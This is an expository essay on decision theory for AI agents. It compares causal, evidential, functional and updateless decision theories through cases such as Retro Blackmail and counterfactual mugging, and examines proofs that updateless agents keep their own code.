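In Retro Blackmail, the CDT agent turns down the patch because it can't affect the instance, the copy of its reasoning inside the researcher's forecast. Soares and Fallenstein would like a decision theory to capture a different argument, which is that the instance runs the same code and receives the same offer, so it will reach the same conclusion as the agent. If the agent accepts the patch, the instance does too and the researcher has no reason to release the virus, whereas if the agent declines, the virus arrives.

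The LDT agent's calculation differs from the CDT agent's only in *r*, the probability that the instance declines. The CDT agent uses the same *r* whether it imagines accepting or declining the patch. The LDT agent sets *r* to 0 when it imagines accepting and to 1 when it imagines declining, so it compares no loss with a loss of $100 million.

LDT relies on more than correlation, although an LDT agent has the same expected losses as an EDT agent when the researcher's forecast is fallible. Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking problem to show how the theories differ. A lesion makes people enjoy smoking and, separately, gives nearly all of them cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. As in Newcomb's problem, something the act can't affect determines whether the agent gets the million, and the agent decides whether to take an extra thousand. The philosophers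 Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, and either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer by offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. The first, which takes effect before the prediction, makes it take one box in Newcomb's problem. The second, which takes effect before the cancer spreads, stops it smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The agent accepts the first because it causes the box to be full, and rejects the second because it would cost $1,000 without improving the agent's health. So the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it, as the agent and the predictor's model do. An FDT agent treats everything that subjunctively depends on its function as varying with its choice, but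 holds the lesion fixed, so it takes one box and smokes.

### A policy chosen before the news

Choosing for every instance doesn't settle how the agent should use information. The usual test case is *counterfactual mugging*. An honest and perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and she asks for the $10.

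| | Heads | Tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code that pays** | −$10 | +$100 | $45 |
| **Code that refuses** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

CDT and EDT agents refuse, since paying can no longer gain them anything. An agent that chooses for every instance of its algorithm but updates on what it sees also refuses, because the coin toss has already ruled out the branch in which the algorithm's answer would earn the $100. Taylor makes this point about Yudkowsky's earlier *timeless decision theory* in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. The theory is dynamically inconsistent here: before the toss, the agent would plan to pay if asked, but afterwards it would refuse. Before the toss, any of these agents would pay up to $45 for code that pays when asked.

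An *updateless* agent pays without rewriting its code. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior beliefs, which is to pay on heads, and follows that policy when the coin lands heads. Whether it pays depends on its prior. If the agent had started out thinking the coin 95% likely to land heads, the expected value of paying would have been $5 − $9.50 = −$4.50, and it would refuse. The break-even point is a 10-in-11 chance of heads.

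Soares and Fallenstein defend this procedure by comparing the policies available to each kind of agent. An updateless agent can choose the policy "do whatever is best given each observation," so it can always behave like an agent that updates. An updating agent can't carry out every policy the updateless agent can choose. Judged by the prior, then, choosing policies never does worse than updating and sometimes does better. I think this argument is sound, but its measure of success is the prior. Someone looking at a coin that shows heads can accept every step and still ask why she should pay $10 on the basis of a probability of one half that she no longer believes.

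An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only B if it saw that B was full. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) calculate what different policies earn when the predictor is right 99% of the time. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see and expect about $11,000. The policy of taking only B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty has an expected value of $990,010. The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the agent finds B empty and gets the $1,000 in the other box.

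The blackmail cases show what each of the two ideas contributes. An agent that chooses for every instance but still updates would pay once the virus was out, so it needs the patch and accepts it when offered. An updateless LDT agent would never pay, so the patch would not change what it does. It also refuses in Evidential Blackmail after the message arrives, because it still compares the two policies as it would have before the message, when refusing had by far the lower expected loss. An EDT agent refuses only if it has installed code to do so in advance.

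FDT and UDT both combine the two ideas, but in slightly different forms. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, chooses the algorithm's output for the current observation without updating on that observation. Wei Dai's first version of UDT did the same. A later version of UDT chooses the whole mapping from observations to acts at once.

### Setting the act or setting the rule

MacDermott and colleagues draw the difference between these theories with a *mechanised* causal graph, which has two layers. The lower layer holds ordinary variables, such as the agent's choice. Each of them has a parent in the upper layer, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a choice is the agent's *decision rule*. In a problem with a single decision, this is just its policy. For Newcomb's problem the graph looks like this:

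```
decision rule -------> prediction rule
      |                      |
      v                      v
   choice                prediction
      |                      |
      +------> payoff <------+
```

A CDT agent sets the choice. This cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the choice, so only the left-hand path to the payoff carries any change. An FDT agent sets the decision rule, and the change travels down both sides. An EDT agent cuts nothing. It supposes that it has observed its choice, infers the rule behind the choice, and infers the prediction from the rule. The formulas are:

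```
EDT:  E[ U | choice = d, observations ]
CDT:  E[ U | do(choice = d), observations ]
FDT:  E[ U | do(rule = r) ]
```

The last line differs from the CDT line in what the agent sets and in leaving out the observations. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed itself to act. Suppose an agent in the transparent problem chooses a rule but first takes it as given that box B is full. Box B then stays full under every rule it considers, so it takes both boxes.

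A further difference hides in the word "rule". Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, and one source code compiles into a policy for each of them. Setting the agent's rule could mean altering the result of a single compilation, which leaves the twin's policy alone. It could also mean altering how the source code compiles in every case, which changes the twin's policy too. MacDermott and colleagues call the resulting models *causal* and *logical-causal*. Combining the choices gives six theories:

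| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | Both | Both | Defect |
| **FDT that updates** | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in these examples because the graph places the prediction downstream of the agent's rule. It still loses in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher works from a separate copy of the original code. Such a theory therefore needs an account of where and when a policy exists. If the policy is a file saved at 7:00, it didn't cause a forecast based on a file from 6:59. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a policy-based version of CDT for AI systems and treats "the nature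 and temporal location of a policy" as something the theory must specify.

The second layer also removes a puzzle about transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor shows the agent a forecast of its act, and the agent's rule is to take one box if and only if B is empty. Any forecast she makes will then be false. In a graph without mechanisms, the choice and the prediction depend on each other, which creates a cycle. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the agent's rule. The predictor can know that the agent would take both boxes if it saw B full, so she leaves B empty.

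### What is the agent choosing?

When an agent deliberates, its code already exists and determines what the agent will do, so "setting the rule" sounds like changing that code retroactively. The phrase has several possible interpretations, with different implications for an agent that can rewrite itself.

One possibility is that every decision is a choice of source code. A predictable agent facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem is just running its program, so the useful question is which program to give the agent. On this view, the program causes both the prediction and the act, so nothing has to work backwards in time, and FDT recommends what CDT would recommend to someone choosing the program in advance.

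This describes an engineer's position well but the agent's rather badly, because the agent didn't write the code it started with. If it chooses new code now, its existing code makes the choice, so a CDT agent will choose as a CDT agent does. Asking which program should have made the choice only moves the question back a step. The view also overstates what an agent can control. Suppose inspectors have already recorded that a robot's program is in C++ and have sent the bill for $100. An agent that could literally choose its source code would choose to have been written in Python. An LDT agent can't do this, because no output of its program changes the language the program is written in. Yudkowsky and Soares put the FDT agent's question more carefully: "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?"

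On another view, the code stays fixed and the agent settles only how that code behaves. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* works this out for a world that is itself a program. Here is a lightly altered version of his model of Newcomb's problem:

```python
def world():
    box_b = 1_000_000 if forecast() == "one" else 0
    extra = 1_000 if agent() == "both" else 0
    return box_b + extra
```

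The predictor's program, `forecast`, always returns what `agent` returns, but somebody has written it quite differently. `world` takes no arguments, so its output is as fixed as the sum of two numbers. But the agent doesn't yet know that output, and it can prove this much:

- If `agent()` returns "one", `world()` returns 1,000,000.
- If `agent()` returns "both", `world()` returns 1,000.

Nesov calls such a statement a *moral argument* for taking one box. The agent proves it and then returns "one", so the second line is true only because its "if" clause is false. The agent usually can't discover facts about its own decision in advance, but it can make them true, and other facts follow from them. It influences the world through all these facts, including facts about `forecast`, whose text looks nothing like its own. An agent that searched `world` for its own name would find only the line about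 the extra $1,000, and would take both boxes.

This avoids the regress, since no earlier program has to be chosen. It also accounts for rewriting, because writing a new program is one of the things a program can do. When an LDT agent accepts the patch in Retro Blackmail, its decision determines that the original code held by the researcher is the kind that accepts patches, but doesn't alter that code.

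Taylor doubts that one can coherently imagine a fixed program returning a different output. A robot might learn that its source code is A and then do X, although it felt free to do Y. Later it simulates A on the same observations and gets X. If it still believes that it could have done Y, it has to imagine a world in which A returns Y, and no such world exists. Taylor's alternative is *policy-dependent source code*. If the robot were going to do Y, it would have a different policy and therefore different code, say B. It would have read "B" when it looked at its code, so imagining that it did Y doesn't require imagining that A returns Y.

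The drawback is an unusual picture of time. We normally assume that what an agent sees now can depend only on what it did earlier. But what Taylor's robot reads in its own source code depends on its whole policy, including what it would do after reading it. Supposing that the code is different also means supposing a different history, in which the programmers typed B.

A commenter on Taylor's essay objects that worlds in which the agent's code is different may differ in other ways too. Suppose an agent has gone left thousands of times and received $10 each time, while going right would pay $5. A world in which its code goes right despite that experience could be unusual in other ways, including how much going right pays. If the agent thinks that one in ten such worlds pays $100 for going right and the rest pay $5, it expects $14.50 from going right. It therefore goes right and gets $5 instead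 of $10.

Taylor replies that the usual approach is even stranger, because it requires that a program which maximises money and knows that left pays more should return "right". Taylor finds it easier to suppose that the program wasn't a pure maximiser, but the agent still loses $5 a turn. Taylor accepts that the difficulty resembles the smoking problem, in which acting differently is evidence of being a different sort of agent.

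The last view locates the dispute in the environment. Consider a program for Newcomb's problem with an extra argument:

```python
def newcomb(policy, override=None):
    forecast = policy()
    choice = override or policy()
    box_b = 1_000_000 if forecast == "one" else 0
    return box_b + (1_000 if choice == "both" else 0)
```

A CDT agent evaluates its options as though it controlled `override`. With a one-boxing policy and an override of "both", the function returns $1,001,000. An LDT agent assumes that it controls only `policy`, so the most it can get is $1,000,000. The CDT agent thinks it can change its action at *run time*, after the forecast, whereas the LDT agent thinks its action was fixed at *compile time*, when the code took its final form. Overrides do exist. For example, a cosmic ray might strike a one-boxing machine at the last moment and make it take both boxes. If agents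 could override their policies at will, and no predictor could foresee it, CDT would be right.

This helps show what an intervention does, but a defender of CDT needn't accept it as a description of what CDT agents believe. Barnett reports a warning from the philosopher James Joyce that talk of interventions doesn't commit anyone to that kind of metaphysics, and that interventions are best understood as suppositions. A CDT agent can know that its act follows from its code and still judge each act by supposing that it performs it.

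When an agent modifies itself, the successor's compile time is the parent's run time. A CDT agent that writes new code at 7:00 treats the writing as an override that no forecast from the old code can reflect, so its successor keeps the 7:00 cut-off. An LDT agent treats the rewrite as another output of a program whose behaviour a predictor could already have worked out.

### Putting the algorithm in a graph

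Whichever view one prefers, the agent has to work out what else would change if its algorithm returned a different output. There is no accepted method for this. Taylor instead asks what would change if the code were different, but concedes that this approach, policy-dependent source code, isn't a worked-out theory either.

MacDermott and colleagues describe the gap as an "epistemic problem". No experiment shows what would happen if a given program returned a different answer everywhere, because the program never does so. By contrast, researchers could in principle learn what a CDT agent needs to know by running a randomised trial. They would find similar agents in the same situation, assign each a random act that no predictor could foresee, and record the results. For updateless CDT, they would assign decision rules instead of acts.

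Soares and Fallenstein examine two attempts to define logical counterfactuals directly. The *graphical* one extends Pearl's method to a graph that contains logical connections as well as causal ones, with a node for the agent's algorithm. For each policy, the agent sets that node to the policy, passes the change along the arrows and records the resulting expected utility. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

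The hard part is drawing the graph. A detailed model of the world contains molecules, not algorithms, so drawing the graph requires recognising that a certain pattern of molecules computes the agent's function, even if the other machine's program is in a different language or its author has disguised it.

The graph also has to link the agent's algorithm to others that aren't exact copies of it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Cooperating is the better choice when the moves match more than 75% of the time, so the agent should cooperate. A graph that linked only exact copies would show the opponent's move as independent, and the agent would defect. This opponent's algorithm refers to the agent's move, but other algorithms may be correlated with the agent's without referring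 to it, and other agents may rely on a rough model of its behavior. The method needs a rule for how much each of these shifts when the agent's node changes, but no such rule exists.

### Searching for proofs

The *proof-based* attempt does without the graph. If the environment is a program E that contains the agent's program A, then the consequences of a policy are whatever follows logically from the assumption that A returns it. In outline, the algorithm is:

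```python
def udt(E, A, outcomes, policies):
    for o in outcomes:              # best outcome first
        for p in policies:
            if provable("A() = p implies E() = o"):
                return p
    return policies[0]
```

Here `provable` means provable in Peano arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein apply this algorithm to Retro Blackmail without giving the agent the option to install the patch. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are to pay and to refuse. The search begins with the best outcome, 0. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, because if A refuses, the researcher's instance of A also refuses, and the researcher doesn't deploy the virus. So the algorithm returns "refuse". It doesn't need to be told where the agent's copies are, since any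 valid proof has to account for them.

No computer could run the algorithm as written, because it needs to know whether a proof exists anywhere in an infinite list. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because their aim is to define the best policy, not to write a practical program. They are more troubled that the algorithm works only when some outcome is provable. That excludes environments with real randomness, and perhaps also environments where other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

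The definition also gives wrong answers because of how logic treats "if". A statement of the form "if *p* then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false. Suppose a program has three policies, High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its entire code is an instruction to return Low. Ask the algorithm which policy would be best for this program:

1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program returns Low.
2. It follows that the program doesn't return Med.
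3. So "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3" is provable, as is the same statement with any other payoff.
4. The search starts with payoff 3. If it tries Med before High, it returns Med.

If the search tries High first, it returns High, which is correct only by luck, since there was an equally good proof for Med. A proof like the one in step 3 is *spurious* because it doesn't show what Med would have brought.

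One might reply that a program which can only return Low never had a choice. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program has to be before we call it an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is one. Taylor considers a view, *counterfactual nonrealism*, on which there is no fact about what would have happened. An agent that doesn't yet know its own act can reason with "if" statements, but they become empty once it finds out. This is awkward when one agent assesses another, because a more powerful agent may already know what the weaker one will do, and then it has no useful "if" statements for judging whether the weaker one chose well.

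An agent that is choosing a successor can partly avoid this problem. It can treat each candidate's behaviour as a fact and work out what follows if *its own* algorithm returns the text of one candidate or another, so it doesn't need to ask what a program that always returns Low would get by returning High. Spurious proofs might still mislead the agent about itself.

Spurious proofs can't mislead the algorithm above. Soares and Fallenstein report that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed it picks the best policy with a provable outcome when it reasons about itself. Suppose it returned Med because of a spurious proof. That proof would rest on a proof that the algorithm doesn't return Med, so Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood.

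This protects an agent that acts only on a proof about the act it goes on to take, but an agent that compares its acts can be misled by a proof about the one it rejects. Suppose an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 bill I get *x*, and if I take the $10 bill I get *y*". It takes the $5 bill if it finds such a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, and otherwise it takes the $10 bill. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 bill I get $5, and if I take the $10 bill I get nothing".

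1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5 bill.
2. Then the first half of S is true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10 bill.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever axioms of this kind prove "if S has a proof, then S", they also prove S.

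Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the smaller bill. Taylor describes the general pattern, in which an agent becomes sure of its act, concludes that any other act would be terrible, and so performs the act it was sure of.

The form of the chicken rule that makes an agent perform any act it has proved it won't perform blocks this. The discussion under Nesov's essay explains why. The set-up lets the agent prove that taking the $10 bill yields $10. If the agent could also prove that taking the bill yields nothing, the two results together would prove that it won't take the bill. The rule would then make it take the bill, so its axioms would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if the axioms are sound, S has no proof. Taylor's policy-dependent source code gets the same result without the rule. The spurious proof depends on what code A does, and the agent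 believes that it would have had different code if it had taken the $10 bill.

Neither remedy covers cases where an agent has probabilities instead of proofs. Soares and Fallenstein consider an algorithm that maximises expected utility conditional on A returning a given policy, but note that this brings back EDT's trouble with conditions of probability zero. MacDermott and colleagues, however, think that updateless EDT, which conditions on the agent's rule and ignores its observations, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Researchers could estimate the probabilities it needs just by watching similar agents, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in cases such as the smoking problem, which some philosophers think is badly defined.

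## Can it be proved that an updateless agent keeps its own code?

An updateless agent already acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it seems to have no use for making commitments, including by rewriting its code. This is a good reason to suspect that updateless decision theory (UDT) is reflectively consistent, but nobody seems to have published a proof until 2025, when Demski and colleagues offered several, which they call mathematical sketches.

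Their proofs concern trust between *agent-moments*. An agent-moment is an agent at the time of a single decision. It trusts another agent-moment if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other. An agent keeps its code if its earlier moments trust its later ones. The definition also applies to a person deciding whether to leave a machine's program alone, which is the case they ultimately hope to reach.

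### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

The proofs cover two versions of Wei Dai's theory:

```
UDT 1.0:  on observing o, choose the act a that maximises  E[ U | I do a on observing o ]
UDT 1.1:  choose the policy π that maximises               E[ U | my policy is π ]
```

Both expectations use the agent's prior. "I do *a*" is a sentence in the agent's own language, so conditioning on it makes sense as long as the agent doesn't yet know what it will do. Both formulas condition on the action instead of intervening on it, so they define evidential versions of UDT.

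Dai replaced UDT 1.0 because an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

On each turn, a UDT 1.0 agent chooses one press and assigns a probability *q* to pressing red on the other turn. Pressing red is worth $5*q* and pressing green $10(1 − *q*), so the agent prefers red when *q* is above two thirds. If *q* is 0.8 on both turns, the agent values red at $4 and green at $2, presses red twice and gets $5. A UDT 1.1 agent compares complete policies, so it presses green twice and gets $10.

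The difficulty arises only because the agent knows which turn it is. If the two turns looked exactly alike, they would count as one observation with one response, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

Now suppose the UDT 1.0 agent has a soldering iron on its first turn, so it can press green and also wire itself to press green on its second turn. Doing both is worth $10 to it, and the best it can do without the iron is worth $4, so it rewires itself. The game is fair because the payoff depends only on which buttons the agent presses. Any proof that UDT 1.0 keeps its code therefore needs an assumption that excludes games like this one.

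### Policies with the rewriting taken out

Demski and colleagues label some of the agent's acts as *self-modifying*. Each of these acts changes how the agent responds to certain observations. Each also has a counterpart in which the agent only pretends to modify itself, and an onlooker couldn't tell the two apart.

For example, a delivery robot might spend its morning soldering in a wire that makes it turn left at a junction in the evening, where it would otherwise have turned right:

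| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Solder in "left" | Turn right |
| **Effective policy** | Pretend to solder | Turn left |

The *effective policy* describes the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. To find it, one replaces a self-modifying act with its double, changes the responses that the act would have changed, and repeats until no self-modifying acts remain. The paper assumes that this procedure always ends with a single answer, which rules out conflicting rewrites and endless chains of rewrites. It also leaves out rewrites that might fail and rewrites whose changes depend on the current policy.

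Under *Policy Fairness*, the formal version of fairness, the agent expects the same utility from any two policies that have the same effective policy. The robot must therefore expect the same utility from soldering as from pretending to solder. It must also expect no benefit from a program that does the same things while using less electricity. The assumption restricts what the agent expects under its prior, which turns out to be more demanding than a condition on the payoffs themselves.

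### One choice for everything

Theorem 1 states that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

The proof takes only a few lines. Consider any policy that involves self-modification. Its effective policy involves none, and removing the rewrites from a policy that has none changes nothing, so the two policies have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, the agent expects the same utility from both. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good rival that leaves the code alone, and the agent can't strictly prefer to modify itself. (It may still break a tie in favour of the soldering iron.)

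This shows that UDT 1.1 passes a test that CDT and EDT fail, but we learn very little about trust from it. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its response to every possible observation in one calculation, so it has no later decision to trust or distrust. Even if it repeats the calculation in the evening, it uses the same prior and gets the same result.

No powerful agent could work like this. A chess program can't settle its reply to every possible position before the game starts, so it has to work out some replies during play. In their 2013 paper on tiling, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore proposed the *Vingean principle*, which says that a tiling result should allow for a successor whose acts the agent can't predict. The agent then has to base its trust on more general facts about how the successor chooses. Similarly, someone who hires a grandmaster to play for her can't predict his moves, or she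 could play as well as he does, but she can still have good reason to expect him to win.

UDT 1.0 is a better candidate for such a result. An agent running it makes a fresh decision on each observation and can be uncertain about its other decisions while making that one.

### Assuming that the agent coordinates

According to Theorem 2, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying act if Policy Fairness and *Policy Coordination* hold. Policy Coordination is the assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent actually follows, then each act in that policy, judged by itself, is also at least as good as the agent's actual act in the same situation.

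The button game violates this assumption when *q* is 0.8. Pressing green twice is worth $10 as a policy, more than the $5 for pressing red twice. But each green press judged by itself is worth $2, less than the $4 for a red one.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the robot strictly prefers to solder in the morning. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is as good as the policy it follows. By Policy Coordination, the morning act in the effective policy is then at least as good as soldering. But that act is pretending to solder, so the robot does not strictly prefer soldering.

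Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result either. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it believes its decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". The proof doesn't require the agent to think about how it makes those decisions.

### Trust without prediction

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from five assumptions that give the agent's reasoning more of a role:

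- **Limited Self-Modification:** Each self-modifying act changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't itself a self-modifying act.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** The agent expects the same utility from a self-modifying act as it would from only pretending, given that it was going to make the new response anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** Consider the best pair of acts for two observations. The agent expects at least as much from doing "whatever the second act of the best pair is" as it would if it could name that act.
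- **Action Coordination:** The agent is certain that the act it would choose for the second observation, considered alone, is also the second act of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what UDT 1.0 will tell it to do.

The proof compares the values of a series of plans. Here it is for the robot, with "plain" meaning an act that isn't self-modifying:

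```
    solder in "left"
 =  pretend to solder, and turn left this evening
 ≤  do the best plain act now, and turn left this evening
 ≤  do the best plain act now, and the evening act that makes the best pair
 ≤  do the best plain act now, and "whatever completes the best pair"
 =  do the best plain act now, and "whatever UDT 1.0 chooses this evening"
 =  do the best plain act now
```

Fine-Grained Fairness gives the first equality. The next two lines hold because the robot can't lose by having more options. Faith in Joint Argmax then lets it replace a particular evening act with a description of that act, and Action Coordination lets it replace that description with another. The robot already knows that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 chooses, so it can drop that condition in the last step. Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best plain act.

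The robot trusts its later self because of what it knows about how that self chooses, as the Vingean principle requires. It never has to work out which way it will turn in the evening.

An earlier version of the proof, in an appendix, requires more coordination. The agent must be certain that learning one of its acts would never change the best choice of another. This condition seems too strong for a delivery robot, since the best turn in the evening will often depend on where it went in the morning. In the main version, the robot need only be certain that its separate choice for the evening agrees with the best pair of morning and evening choices.

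Faith in Joint Argmax is harder to accept than it sounds. Suppose the robot estimates that turning left tonight is worth $100 and turning right $20, but thinks there is a 5% chance that an error in its own calculation will make it turn right. It then expects $100 from turning left, but only 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $20 = $96 from "whatever completes the best pair". It would therefore pay up to $4 to hard-code "left".

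To exclude such cases, the assumption requires the agent to know exactly how much its future choice will be worth, or to overestimate it, even though it may not know what the choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle.

The paper raises two other concerns. First, the proof places one expectation inside another, so the agent's probabilities have to describe themselves, and the known way of doing this without contradiction would take more computing than any real machine could do. Second, the limits on self-modification are severe. The paper conjectures that they can be relaxed a good deal, but that some will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good idea, because at any given time it has seen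 only some of the consequences.

### What a rewrite is evidence of

Fine-Grained Fairness looks like one of the milder assumptions, but it excludes the most interesting attempt at a counterexample.

The attempted proof starts from EDT. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that Son-of-EDT tries to benefit agents whose choices were correlated with its parent's at the time of the rewrite, and doesn't cooperate with others merely because its own choices correlate with theirs. It will also keep collecting evidence about which agents were correlated with its parent, and change whom it helps accordingly.

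In an online exchange with Demski, a critic extends this argument to updateless agents. Even under the same prior, an agent's later decision may correlate with facts that its earlier decision doesn't correlate with. The earlier agent then has a reason to stop its later self from acting on those correlations.

Suppose a small program is going to grow into an enormous computer over many years, and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against another enormous computer, which strangers have built. The payoffs are the same as before (2 or 0 for cooperating, 3 or 1 for defecting). The prior says that the computers' moves will match 90% of the time, because by then both will reason in much the same way. But what the small program does today is no evidence about the strangers' computer, which it expects to cooperate with a probability of 90% in any case. The values are:

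| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Large computer makes the choice** | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| **Small program installs the choice today** | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Left to itself, the large computer will follow UDT and cooperate, which is worth 1.8. The small program also follows UDT, but it prefers to install code that defects, because that is worth 2.8. Its successor therefore won't be the same kind of updateless agent.

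Fine-Grained Fairness rules out this case by requiring the two figures for defection to be equal. The game is fair, but the assumption fails because the agent treats its rewrite and its later act as evidence of different things.

Demski replies that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is when an agent tiles. To exclude the counterexample, one would assume that an act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. He agrees that this is a big assumption but thinks it is the sort that UDT needs anyway. He sees deciding now and deciding later as different "rituals of cognition", Yudkowsky's phrase for the way an agent arrives at its policy, and outcomes in a fair environment aren't supposed to depend on those.

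The critic accepts that the assumption would work but doubts that it is often true. A person deciding how to program an AI probably correlates mostly with other people and other evolved species, while a superintelligence making the same decision a thousand years later, with a computer the size of Jupiter, probably correlates mostly with other superintelligences.

Demski says he treats such assumptions as sanity checks. A theory should tile in the easy cases where they hold, and behave at least somewhat reasonably elsewhere. He would count it as a success if UDT stopped tiling without the assumption but still chose its successor sensibly. However, he thinks it quite plausible that UDT needs to be generalised.

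The critic seems more convincing on how often the assumption holds. An agent that changes a lot as it grows will usually come to resemble different agents, so the assumption is least plausible for the successors that matter most. Demski's defence is still a reasonable account of what the theorems are for. They show that UDT doesn't give *itself* a reason to change its code when deciding early and deciding late are evidence of the same things.

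An LDT agent that chooses the output of its algorithm, instead of conditioning on its act, avoids the problem only if the small program and the large computer run the same algorithm in the relevant sense. If they don't, the small program has no more control over the strangers' move than an EDT agent in its place would.

### When the prior is bad

The theorems also take the prior as given. An updateless agent always judges its policies by that prior, so it needs to start with a good one.

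Demski illustrates the danger with a world of lizards who reward agents for behaving as if they updated. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 1% chance to living among such lizards and a 99% chance to living on Earth. The lizards pay $10,000 to any agent whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. On Earth, a policy of paying the mugger is worth $45, as before. Under this prior, paying is worth $44.55 and refusing is worth $100, so the agent refuses even after it has seen that it is on Earth. An updating agent would by then have stopped giving the lizard world any weight.

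One objection is that a broad prior will also include creatures that reward the opposite behaviour, so the effects might cancel out. Demski concedes that he overstated the problem but doubts that everything would cancel. He still expects that in many situations, imaginary worlds will influence an updateless agent more than its knowledge of its own world does.

The problem is worse for an agent with limited computing power, because it starts out ignorant of mathematics as well as the world. The leading model of such an agent is *logical induction*, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market of simple trading programs, and sets them so that no trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The prices become sensible in the long run, but early on they can be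 almost anything. An agent that kept the commitments it would have made when it first started thinking would therefore be following more or less arbitrary instructions.

Demski and colleagues think that the remedy lies in a feature UDT already has, and they illustrate it with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The predictor uses a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, she lets the agent watch some practice tosses. There are two versions:

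- In Version A, if the coin lands tails, she asks only what the agent would have done on heads after seeing *these* practice tosses.
- In Version B, she considers every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying.

In Version A, the agent should learn from the practice tosses and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10 in 11. After nine heads in nine tosses, that probability is exactly 10 in 11, and the agent is indifferent. After ten heads in ten tosses, the probability is 11 in 12, so paying has an expected value of about −$0.83 and the agent refuses.

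In Version B, the agent should pay no matter what it sees. Being willing to pay after ten heads costs $10 only if the coin then lands heads again. The prior probability of eleven heads in a row is 1/12, so the expected cost is about $0.83. But this willingness raises the agent's overall chance of paying by 1/11, the prior probability of ten heads in ten tosses. If the final toss is tails, which has a prior probability of 1/2, this gives the agent an extra 1/11 chance of getting the $100. The expected gain is about $4.55, well above the cost.

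UDT thus acts as if it had updated in one version but not in the other. It does so when its act in one branch doesn't affect how likely the other branches are or how well it does in them. If agents could treat the results of their own calculations this way, a bad initial prior would matter much less.

Suppose a safe holding $100 opens when someone enters the last three digits of the product of some enormous numbers. Before doing the multiplication, the agent may think each of the 1,000 possible codes is equally likely, so entering any one of them is worth 10 cents. If the agent can treat the result of the multiplication as an observation, it can choose the policy "enter the digits I arrive at", which is worth nearly $100 if it multiplies reliably.

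But it isn't clear what counts as an observation here. As an agent thinks, all its probabilities change a little, and no short list of new facts sums up the difference. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire belief state as the observation, so that a policy is a function from belief states to acts.

This is a problem because, on any given day, a logical inductor has meaningful prices for only a limited set of statements, and a statement listing all of tomorrow's prices is much longer than any of them. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed adding rules for these long statements. Under these rules, today's price for any claim must equal the average of the prices the claim might have tomorrow, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each possible price list is. The agent can then treat each day's thinking as an ordinary update on the next price list.

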